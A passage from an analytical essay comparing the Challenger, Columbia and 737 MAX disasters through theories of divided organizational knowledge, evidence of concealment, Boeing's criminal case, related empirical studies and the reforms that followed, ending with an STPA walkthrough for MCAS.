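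The evidence came from companies that made machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Kasper Instruments was a leading maker of machines that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer during printing. The next generation of machines left a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer, so the mechanism that set the gap had to be much more accurate. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's version and judged it a copy of their own machine. Most of the parts looked familiar, and the engineers did not see how much the relationship between the parts had changed.

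This theory predicts the most danger after a modest redesign, because a completely new product would force people to examine the links again. The danger it describes can arise without a steep hierarchy or a history of tolerated damage. Engineers could talk every day and still miss the same connection if they all had the same outdated picture of the product.

Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event leads to the next so fast that there is little time or slack to recover. He called an accident "normal" when several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, even if such accidents are rare.

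His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not help because workers had left two valves closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let out cooling water. A control-room light suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the plant had sent the command to shut it. Other readings made the operators think there was too much water in the reactor's cooling system, so they cut back the emergency water that the reactor needed.

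Perrow's theory predicts accidents even in organizations where everyone shares what they know, because no one has yet worked out the dangerous combination. It also implies that a new safety device can create a new danger, because it is another part that can interact with the rest. The theory applies only to accidents caused by such unforeseen interactions. Perrow used the term "component failure accident" for a breakdown in one part that leads to further failures along an expected path. Challenger fits that description better, since the engineers had described how a cold seal could fail and what would happen next.

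### The three disasters compared

No single theory covers all three cases.

| Mechanism | Challenger | Columbia | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists could not judge each other's work | Partly: some engineers stayed silent, but managers followed the main argument | Present: NASA relied on Boeing to interpret Crater | Present: separate FAA groups handled the design and the pilots' manual |
| Reports lost detail on the way up | Present: the 1985 temperature finding was left out of the top-level review | Present: the main uncertainties did not reach the official minutes | Present: the 2016 discussion of repeated activation stayed out of the certification records |
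| Warnings looked weak, mixed or routine | Present | Present | Mostly absent: engineers asked direct questions about the danger |
| Overseers depended on the people they checked | Present | Present | Present: the FAA had delegated most certification plans to Boeing |
| Normalization of deviance | Present | Present from before the first flight | Absent: MCAS had no history of tolerated failures in service |
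| A decoy drew attention away (Turner) | Ice on the launch pad | Tiles and the landing gear door | Possibly the other cockpit warnings |
| Familiar parts had new links (Henderson and Clark) | Minor: a stronger leak test damaged the putty | Absent: foam had struck the orbiter since 1981 | Central: new engines and software changed how the aircraft behaved |
| Failures combined in a way nobody foresaw (Perrow) | Absent | Mostly absent: managers knew foam could be dangerous | Partly: engineers knew of several effects but never tested them together |

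The table shows why the phrase "normalization of deviance" describes both shuttle disasters well but fits the MAX poorly. The FAA certified the aircraft 19 months before the Lion Air crash, and Lion Air's narrow escape from MCAS came the day before the crash, so there was no series of similar escapes for people to get used to. Boeing did record the test pilot's slow reaction in six versions of a document, which suggests that the finding had become familiar, but that is different from watching a part fail in service and deciding to keep using it.

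Structural secrecy fits all three cases to some degree, but it may be too general to explain them on its own. Every large organization has specialists, summaries and regulators who need information from the people they regulate, and most have no such disasters. The theory identifies where information is likely to disappear, but explaining why a particular omission led to a disaster also requires something more specific, such as a false assumption or a change in the design.

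### Early labels and unreviewed changes

In all three cases, people had described the problem in reassuring terms before the final decisions. NASA called O-ring erosion an acceptable risk and foam loss a maintenance matter. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation below catastrophic and, in some early briefings, presented MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system.

Such labels save time, and an organization cannot re-examine millions of parts at every review. But a label can stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. Reviewers see the conclusion first, and if it is reassuring, they have little reason to ask how someone reached it. For example, someone who saw only the hazard grade for MCAS would not have known that the grade was based on the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds.

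A label can persist even after an accident. *NASA Cultures* reports that a few days after Columbia broke up, Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause, explaining that NASA had been "comfortable with it".

A severe grade does not guarantee a careful review either, as NASA's 1983 waiver for Challenger's booster joint shows. NASA's acceptance of the risk mattered more than the grade, because later reviewers took it to mean that someone had already dealt with the problem.

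The other recurring problem is that people changed one part without reviewing everything the change affected. The clearest examples are the 2016 redesign of MCAS on the MAX and the software correction that disabled the plane's sensor alert. In both cases, people checked the change against its immediate purpose but missed its effect on another group's work.

Challenger is a less clear example, because Thiokol and NASA knew that the stronger leak test damaged the putty. They missed the larger consequence, that frequent damage from the test made other damage look less alarming.

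For Columbia, the unreviewed change was mainly organizational. Boeing had moved the Crater safety analysis to a new office in Houston without a test comparable to the one engineers normally do to show that a replacement part works with the parts around it. NASA's own staff lacked the training to check the result. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA examine changes to its own structure for unintended effects, because the risk of error rises at first when old and new ways of working compete.

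## Was divided knowledge really the cause?

The explanations so far assume that the people in charge would have decided differently if they had known the right facts. Some investigators and critics argue instead that people with authority knew enough to stop but went ahead anyway, or hid what they knew from others who might have stopped them. The two accounts overlap, because hiding a fact from someone is one way of dividing knowledge. They differ on why some people lacked the facts and on whether sharing those facts would have prevented the disaster.

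### Did NASA and Thiokol know enough to stop?

Nine months after Challenger was lost, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) disputed the Rogers Commission's emphasis on poor communication. The committee agreed that Marshall should have told higher managers about Thiokol's concerns, but it thought the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors. All levels of shuttle management had received information about the flawed joint, yet nobody proposed grounding the fleet, and NASA kept flying while it worked through a 27-month plan to fix it. The committee blamed the goal of 24 launches a year and accepted that Congress and the White House had helped create that pressure, which makes this part of the report hard to dismiss as self-serving.

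Thiokol's reversal on the night before the launch is good evidence that a lack of knowledge was not the obstacle there. Robert Lund had heard his engineers' whole case before he changed his mind, and the private discussion produced no new measurements. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The Online Ethics Center also attributes Lund's change to pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management.

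Roger Boisjoly testified that management was under a lot of pressure to launch and had made a very tough decision that he disagreed with. In later lectures he was harsher and blamed intimidation by the customer. He was a participant with a strong view of who was at fault, but he is not the only source for the argument. Lund himself described how the burden of proof had shifted that night.

Charles Perrow, whose theory of normal accidents does not fit Challenger, complained in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* that explanations based on culture leave out power. He thought it mattered more that managers could overrule the engineers, and did, than that both groups shared a habit of accepting damage.

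There is also evidence that managers held information back. Stanley Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level. Before the main call, he described the concerns to William Lucas, Marshall's director, but by his own account did not pass on a colleague's advice that Lucas should take part. Lawrence Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem and that the readiness review record would show it, but the inquiry found no mention of it in several inches of review papers for Challenger's flight. The inquiry also concluded that as the joint problems grew more serious, NASA had minimized them in management briefings. Allan McDonald alerted the inquiry to the teleconference.

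According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the inquiry concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Those are very different accusations, because a manager who knew took a risk with other people's lives, while one who should have known may have misjudged the evidence he had or never received it.

### What did Boeing hide?

The evidence of concealment is stronger for the MAX. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. They pointed to the missing information about MCAS in pilots' manuals, the test pilot's slow reaction, and the sensor alert that did not work.

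They also found a financial motive. Under a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on that contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

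This goal influenced both engineering and public statements. In 2013 an engineer proposed that the aircraft compute an airspeed to check against its measured one. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the question, Boeing announced that experienced 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, wrote in March 2017 that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require such a course.

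Pressure may also explain why some people stayed silent. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that a change to the electronics has not broken something else. The software correction that disabled the sensor alert was a mistake of that kind, though nobody has shown that the canceled testing would have caught it.

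The alert shows how a mistake can turn into concealment. Boeing and its supplier accidentally broke it in 2015. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 but kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 MAX aircraft had left the factory with the alert broken. The supplier wrongly believed that Boeing had told its customers.

Elsewhere the evidence of intent is weaker. The request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual came hours after the system's 2016 redesign, but the committee's staff wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the two. They also acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to share the slow simulator test.

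### Fraud charges without a trial of the company

Prosecutors treated part of this as a crime. Most of the table comes from the case history in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a decision by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The failed plea deal comes from WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026), and the last step comes from Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

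| Date | Step in the criminal cases |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility. |
| March 2022 | A Texas jury acquitted Forkner in a separate trial. |
| May 2024 | The department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate program against fraud. |
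| Later in 2024 | Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. |
| May 2025 | The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested $1.1 billion. |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismissed the charge at the department's request. |
| March 2026 | The appeals court denied petitions from victims' families to undo the agreements and the dismissal. |
| May 2026 | The appeals court refused to rehear the case. |

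In their case against Boeing, prosecutors alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. They did not charge the company with building an aircraft it knew to be unsafe.

Forkner's messages, made public in October 2019, support both sides of the argument. In them, he described a November 2016 simulator session in which MCAS had acted at low speed, and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". If he meant this literally, he did not know about the redesign when he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, and his mistake clearly illustrates divided knowledge. But by November he had reason to correct what he had told the FAA, and prosecutors argued that he deliberately failed to do so. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat. The jury found that prosecutors had not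 proved their case against him beyond reasonable doubt. The verdict does not clear Boeing, which had already admitted responsibility.

No jury tested that admission. Prosecutors told O'Connor that a trial might end in acquittal, according to WTOP News. The final agreement included $444.5 million for victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programs, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). It let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant and avoid an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor thought the agreement failed to secure the necessary accountability, but concluded that he had no authority to block the dismissal for that reason.

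Two appeals court rulings leave open whether Boeing hid anything. The Fifth Circuit decided only whether the Justice Department had respected the families' rights as victims, and held that it could not review the merits of the dismissal. In a separate investor lawsuit over alleged concealment, the Fourth Circuit reversed a ruling that had let investors sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

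### Did people calculate, or conform?

Vaughan disputed the concealment account in the case of Challenger. She argued that the people involved had followed NASA's rules, and that none of them launched believing the crew was in serious danger. The press and many readers of the official inquiry had concluded that managers under pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. Vaughan did not deny the pressure, but she described a "culture of production" in which engineers and managers traded cost, schedule and safety against each other every day, so a choice that now looks reckless seemed ordinary to them.

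Some of the best evidence for this comes from Boisjoly, who told the Rogers Commission that he had copied his main chart for the teleconference word for word from the August 1985 briefing, where Thiokol had advised that the shuttle could keep flying. One point on the chart was that the O-ring could keep contact during the first 170 milliseconds, which Boisjoly called his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. The managers were therefore looking at evidence that Thiokol had previously used to reassure them, while Boisjoly was arguing that it was no longer reassuring in the cold.

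The claim that everyone followed the rules is less certain. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that the formal readiness review had followed procedure, but thought Reinartz might have violated a NASA directive by not telling the head of space flight about the teleconference. Rules can also leave wide discretion to the people who apply them. Mulloy, for example, had the authority to waive his own launch constraint, and did so six times.

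Deliberate gambling would also have made little sense for NASA, since losing a shuttle would do far more harm than a delay. Marshall's managers probably did not believe the seal would fail. But someone can be sincere and still be reckless, for example by giving too little weight to a warning because accepting it would be inconvenient. That kind of recklessness may be the most accurate account of the teleconference, and neither "calculated wrongdoing" nor "conformity" describes it very well.

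Vaughan's reply does not fit Boeing well, because employees there put a calculation in writing when they planned to play down the fact that MCAS was a new function. But that calculation was about cost, certification and training. The documents do not show people weighing the risk of a crash and accepting it.

### If one person had known everything

One way to test whether divided knowledge caused a disaster is to imagine a single competent person who had every relevant fact that existed at the time. If that person would probably have made the same decision, the main cause was something else. Nobody can run this experiment, but in each case some people came fairly close to knowing all the relevant facts.

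| Who | What they knew | What they lacked | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Lund of Thiokol, January 1986 | His engineers' full case against launching | A comparison of seal damage and temperature across all flights | Advised against the launch, then for it later that evening |
| Rodney Rocha of NASA, January 2003 | The size of the foam and the doubts about the Crater model | Pictures of the wing, and the authority to order them | Asked for pictures, then agreed that the flight was safe |
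| Boeing's engineers and pilots, June 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly on a false reading | A test of how crews would cope with MCAS and the other alarms together | Decided that MCAS did not need a redesign for this |
| The FAA, December 2018 | How MCAS worked, and that it had contributed to one crash | Boeing had no record of sending it the slow simulator result | Let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software |

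None of these people used the facts to stop the flight or change the design, which suggests that gathering knowledge is not enough. But the table is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because everyone in it had worked with the problem for some time or was under pressure from colleagues, and Rocha had no power to decide. A newcomer with authority might have read the same facts differently.

Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, could have stopped the **Challenger** launch and had not spent the evening arguing about it. The Rogers Commission thought they would very probably have stopped it if they had known everything, and a short delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of the crew. But Headquarters had let flights continue after the August briefing, and Mulloy favored launching although he knew nearly everything the engineers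 did. On balance, telling Aldrich and Moore that the engineers still objected would probably have stopped the launch. That makes divided knowledge a real cause, but a few managers kept the knowledge divided by deciding that their superiors did not need it.

In the case of **Columbia**, Linda Ham, who chaired the managers' team, would quite possibly have allowed the pictures if she had known that the engineers studying the strike wanted them and were using their model far outside its tested range. But knowing this would not have changed her belief that nothing could be done about serious damage, or her concern about the next launch.

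Sharing what people at NASA knew would have improved the chance of getting pictures of the shuttle, but it could not by itself have saved the crew. NASA worked out a possible rescue only after the accident, so even someone who knew everything that anyone at NASA knew during the flight would not have had that plan. Someone would still have had to order the analysis within a few days.

A court has considered a version of this question for the **737 MAX**. Victims' families had rights in the criminal case only if Boeing's alleged crime had directly and proximately harmed the people on board, and Judge O'Connor ruled that it had. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, explains the reasoning in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). He writes that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, the FAA would have required training, and trained pilots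 would have prevented both crashes. Cassell is an advocate, but his claim that the FAA would have required training is plausible, since the FAA official who dealt with the manual did not know about the redesign.

It is less certain that sharing the knowledge would have prevented the disasters. By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, Boeing had described MCAS to airlines and the FAA had ordered a revised emergency procedure. This written information was not enough to save the flight. Practice might have saved it, but the captain reportedly had not trained on his airline's MAX simulator, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

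Events between the two crashes are also evidence that facts alone might not have changed the decision. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. Because the estimate covered decades, officials may have thought the risk was tolerable for the few months a software change would take. In January 2019 Boeing still maintained that MCAS did not affect flight safety and recommended the lowest level of training, which pilots could complete by reading printed material. On 1 March the FAA warned Boeing that this level of training might not be enough, and Flight 302 crashed nine days later.

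Yet even this episode involved some divided knowledge. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. An FAA specialist who knew all the facts in 2016 would probably have demanded more training or a safer design, whereas a Boeing manager who knew them would have had a strong financial reason not to propose either change.

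### Why three disasters cannot settle the question

All of this evidence comes from disasters, which creates a selection problem. NASA and its contractors flew 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident and 87 more between the two losses. Specialists also worked apart on those flights, and senior managers relied on summaries. If divided knowledge was present on 111 safe missions as well as two fatal ones, finding it after an accident does not show that it caused the accident.

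The missing figure is how often knowledge was divided when nothing went wrong. By Bayes' rule, learning that an organization has divided knowledge multiplies the odds of disaster by this ratio:

share of disasters with divided knowledge ÷ share of successes with divided knowledge

Suppose every disaster involved divided knowledge. If 95 percent of successful projects did too, divided knowledge would be only about 1.05 times as common in disasters as in successes, and an inspector who found it would learn almost nothing about a project's risk. If only 20 percent of successful projects did, it would be five times as common in disasters, and finding it would be a serious warning. Studying more disasters cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

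Knowledge was divided on nearly every mission, so that division cannot explain why Challenger was lost and the flight before it was not. The unusually cold joint on Challenger and the large piece of foam that struck Columbia explain the timing better. Divided knowledge could still explain why NASA remained exposed to those dangers for so long. The safe flights give this some support and should not be counted simply as successes, because several returned with damaged seals or missing foam.

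### How often do working teams miss an interface?

In *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development* (2004), Manuel Sosa, Steven Eppinger and Craig Rowles measured divided work in a project that succeeded, the development of a Pratt & Whitney airliner engine. The engine had 54 main components, each with its own design team. The researchers asked experienced engineers which components depended on each other, for example because they touched or because heat, force or fluid passed between them. Separately, they asked the teams which other teams they had dealt with on technical questions. They then compared the two sets of answers for all 2,862 possible links, counting each direction as its own link.

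| | Teams reported contact | Teams reported no contact |
|---|---|---|
| Known interface between the components | 349 | 220 |
| No known interface | 74 | 2,219 |

The teams had left 220 of the 569 known interfaces (39 percent) unattended. Gaps were more common where an interface crossed the boundary between two groups of teams, and less common where the components depended strongly on each other. There were also 74 contacts between teams with no known interface, and some of those teams may have discovered a dependence that the engineers had left off the list.

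This supports the claim that an organization's boundaries affect which connections people discuss. But the engine still went into airline service, which shows that a missing conversation is a weak predictor of disaster. The engine was developed from an earlier one, so many interfaces may have needed no discussion, and separate integration teams may have dealt with others. The researchers did not measure whether the unattended interfaces caused more faults.

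*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), by Nachiappan Nagappan, Brendan Murphy and Victor Basili, did relate organization to faults. It covered more than 3,400 program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista, some of which failed after release. It used eight measures to describe the organization behind each file, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of those had since left, and how far up the hierarchy one had to go to find a single manager responsible for most of the changes.

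They built a statistical model from two-thirds of the files and tested its predictions on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Precision is the share of files flagged by the model that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that it flagged.

| Information used to predict failures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
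| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between files | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures predicted failures better than measures of the code itself. The comparison includes files that worked, so it avoids the selection problem of studying only disasters. But the organizational measures may predict failures without causing them. Difficult or important files may attract more engineers and more changes, and would then fail more often however Microsoft organized the work. The measures are also based on who edited and managed each file, which is only indirectly related to who knew what. And the failures were ordinary software faults in one company's product, which may have little in common with the loss of an aircraft.

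### Experiments that divide the facts on purpose

To show that divided knowledge itself causes bad decisions, an experiment has to change only how facts are distributed. Garold Stasser and William Titus did this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Students in groups of four chose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts. In some groups, every member received all the facts. In others, the researchers divided the best candidate's strengths among the members, so that the facts each person saw made a rival look better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, and researchers have since used the same design to test groups of AI models.

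Together, the members of each group had enough information to identify the best candidate. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose that candidate, compared with only about 18 percent when the facts were divided among the members. Discussion rarely corrected the first impressions members had formed alone.

Part of the reason is arithmetic, which Stasser and Titus set out in later work. If each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to only one person has a 30 percent chance of coming up. A fact known to all four members has a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Groups therefore tend to discuss what everybody already knows, even when nobody is hiding anything and no boss is present.

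Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information. Groups mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the facts that only one member held, and those that brought out more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Talking through computers rather than face to face affected neither the sharing of those facts nor the quality of decisions. That is a reason to doubt that a video link alone would have changed the outcome of the Challenger teleconference, although it might have shown the other sites that the engineers were unhappy.

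These experiments provide the best evidence that dividing facts can cause failure without pressure or concealment, but they do not show how often this happens in engineering. The researchers chose facts that pointed to the right answer when combined, whereas real evidence can remain ambiguous even when it is complete. The participants usually had no careers or launch schedules at stake, and no one could overrule the rest of the group.

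Columbia is the closest match to the laboratory setting, because the engineers' doubts about Crater never reached the managers' meeting. The Challenger teleconference is a poor match, because the managers heard the engineers' case and rejected it.

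## Which remedies were tried, and did they work?

No single reform could have fixed both shuttle programs' problems, because Challenger's managers heard the engineers' objection and overruled it, while Columbia's managers never heard most of the engineers' doubts. Some later remedies gave a person or office a view of the whole system. Others gave someone outside the project the power to stop it, or changed how engineers search for hazards.

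### A safety office without power

The Rogers Commission wanted an independent safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created an office at Headquarters in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the office set policy without controlling the people who did the safety work. Individual programs paid for that work, so their budgets affected how much safety support they could "buy". Congressional auditors concluded in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organization. By 2003, one division chief at Johnson Space Center had to give Headquarters an independent assessment of his own activities.

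The safety staff also had no overall view of the shuttle's hazards. From 2001 the program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards across the whole vehicle, and Boeing examined only the subsystems. NASA did keep a list of 5,396 hazards from individual parts, but such a list cannot show how two parts might harm each other. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these hazards and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

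The board compared NASA with the Navy's nuclear reactor program, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy program's engineers controlled the technical requirements and any exceptions to them, independently of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. When nobody dissented, managers had to look for weaknesses themselves. The program had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA did not use its own accidents to train new engineers. A shuttle is not much like a submarine reactor, so the Navy's record does not prove that the same arrangement would have saved Columbia.

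The board recommended a similar technical authority for the shuttle, funded directly by Headquarters and with no responsibility for the schedule. The authority alone would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly, and it would analyze hazards across the whole vehicle. In October 2002, the shuttle program, which had launch dates to meet, had decided not to record the loss of bipod foam as an anomaly. Under the board's plan, the technical authority would have made that decision.

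NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 for independent tests and analysis. Its first director was Ralph Roe, who had managed vehicle engineering during Columbia's last flight. At first, the center had trouble getting NASA to listen. NASA was building more than 20 computer models to predict how debris would come off, where it would go and what damage it would do. The *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) observed that errors in one model would carry into the next, yet NASA had largely designed the models without considering how they depended on each other. Roe formally asked for a pause to evaluate the models, but NASA ignored him. The center and others later did some limited reviews.

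A clearer test of independent authority came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might come off another part of the tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, because a crew with a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. The shuttle flew safely. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin knew who objected and why, but he could still take the risk.

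### Did the foam stop falling?

The Columbia board set 15 conditions for the next flight. An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged that NASA had met 12 of them. The other three, which Spaceflight Now described as the most critical, required NASA to stop debris from coming off the tank, toughen the orbiter against impacts, and develop ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. One of the 12 was a detailed plan for changing NASA's organization, which is easier to produce than the change itself.

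NASA removed the bipod ramps, one of which had shed the foam that fatally damaged Columbia, and installed heaters in their place. It kept two other large foam ramps, which protected cables and pipes on the tank from the airflow. Foam had come off these ramps on two early flights, but NASA had no evidence of a loss since then and judged their flight history satisfactory. However, on about 30 percent of missions, nobody could tell from the pictures whether the tank had lost foam. NASA was again using past success as evidence of safety, a practice the Columbia board had criticized.

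Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, and a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound broke off one of the remaining ramps but missed the orbiter. According to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*, shuttle officials pledged not to launch again until they had solved the foam-shedding problem. NASA removed the two ramps before the next flight.

The back-up measures did better. The Return to Flight Task Group described a layered plan to remove the dangerous debris, then add warning devices and special procedures in case some remained. New cameras recorded the foam loss. In orbit, the crew examined the heat shield with sensors on a long boom, and the shuttle turned over near the space station so astronauts there could photograph its underside. These inspections revealed two strips of filler sticking out between the tiles, and a spacewalking astronaut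 pulled them out. Columbia's engineers had asked for pictures three times. After 2003 NASA made inspection routine, so nobody had to prove there was damage before asking to look.

The shuttles flew 22 more missions after Columbia and lost none, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that average, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 percent (111/113 raised to the power 22).

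### How Boeing and the FAA repaired MCAS

MCAS had relied on one sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA required changes to address each of these problems before the 737 MAX could fly again.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One false reading could activate MCAS | The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and guards against activation on a false reading |
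| MCAS could activate again after the pilot used the trim switch | It can act once, and not again until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
| Repeated movements could overpower the elevator | It stops while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft |
| Safety depended on a quick reaction | The aircraft must remain safe after any foreseeable stabilizer failure even if the crew is slow to act |
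| Most aircraft could not show the sensor alert | The alert works on every MAX |

With only two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which reading is right, so it disables MCAS. This is sensible because losing MCAS is far less dangerous than a false activation.

Boeing at first concentrated on when MCAS would activate and reset. The FAA then took a broader view, and the two organizations reviewed an integrated safety assessment, which covered the failures that could move the stabilizer and what the crew would face. They found another fault, which a repair limited to the cause of the crashes would have missed. This fault, in the flight-control computers, was extremely unlikely but also required a pilot to act in time. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two computers and shuts down a wrong stabilizer command.

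The review took more than 60,000 hours of FAA work, with more than 40 staff on it full time. The FAA also handled every approval of the MCAS changes itself. No regulator could give that much attention to every software change on every aircraft. The repair of MCAS therefore shows what a whole-system check can find when an airliner is already grounded and under worldwide scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence of what ordinary certification can find.

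After the MAX returned to service in November 2020, a false angle-of-attack reading could still set off the stick shaker on one side of the cockpit, along with other misleading warnings. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to retrofit the fleet with an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed alarms.

### New rules and new reporting lines

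In December 2020, Congress changed the certification process to address failures in the history of MCAS. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain approvals. It must also individually approve the manufacturer's employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and their managers may not interfere with that work.

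The FAA's rule on system safety assessments, in force since 26 September 2024, explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. It also limits how long a dangerous hidden fault can remain undetected. But it applies mainly to new applications for certification, and it might not have exposed the flaw in MCAS. Boeing had wrongly graded a false activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single failures would not have applied to it. The older rule already required manufacturers to consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems", so the duty to look for interactions was not new.

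After the reforms, the FAA still delegates some approval work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority to do this work for another three years. Since September 2025 it has also let Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft again, a job the FAA had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

In September 2019 Boeing announced that its engineers would report to the company's chief engineer instead of the heads of its business units. It also created a safety organization with access to a new committee of the board of directors. This gave engineers some distance from the people responsible for sales and schedules. It did less for chief project engineers such as Michael Teal, who had been responsible for the whole MAX while its engineers reported to other people. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that the new structure had reduced but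 not removed opportunities to retaliate against employees who did certification work. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety.

### Searching for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when nothing breaks. Engineers using STPA start with the harm and work back to the commands that could cause it, whereas failure mode and effects analysis, a common older method, involves examining how each part could fail and what would follow. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, divides the work into four steps, which can be applied to the original MCAS.

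1. **Define the harm.** The loss to prevent is a fatal crash. One hazard that could lead to it is a stabilizer tilted so far that the elevator cannot hold the nose up.
2. **Draw who controls what.** MCAS commands the stabilizer and receives a reading from one sensor. The pilots command the elevator, the trim and the cutout switches, and they rely on the instruments, the alarms and the feel of the column.
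3. **List the unsafe commands.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The causes may include a false reading, missing feedback, a mistaken belief or two controllers working against each other.

For the single MCAS command "nose down", the third step gives a short table.

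| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| MCAS does not give it | The nose is very high and the column feels too light |
| MCAS gives it when it should not | The real angle of attack is normal |
| MCAS gives it at the wrong time | The pilot has just trimmed the nose back up |
| MCAS continues it too long | The stabilizer passes the point where the elevator can still counter it |

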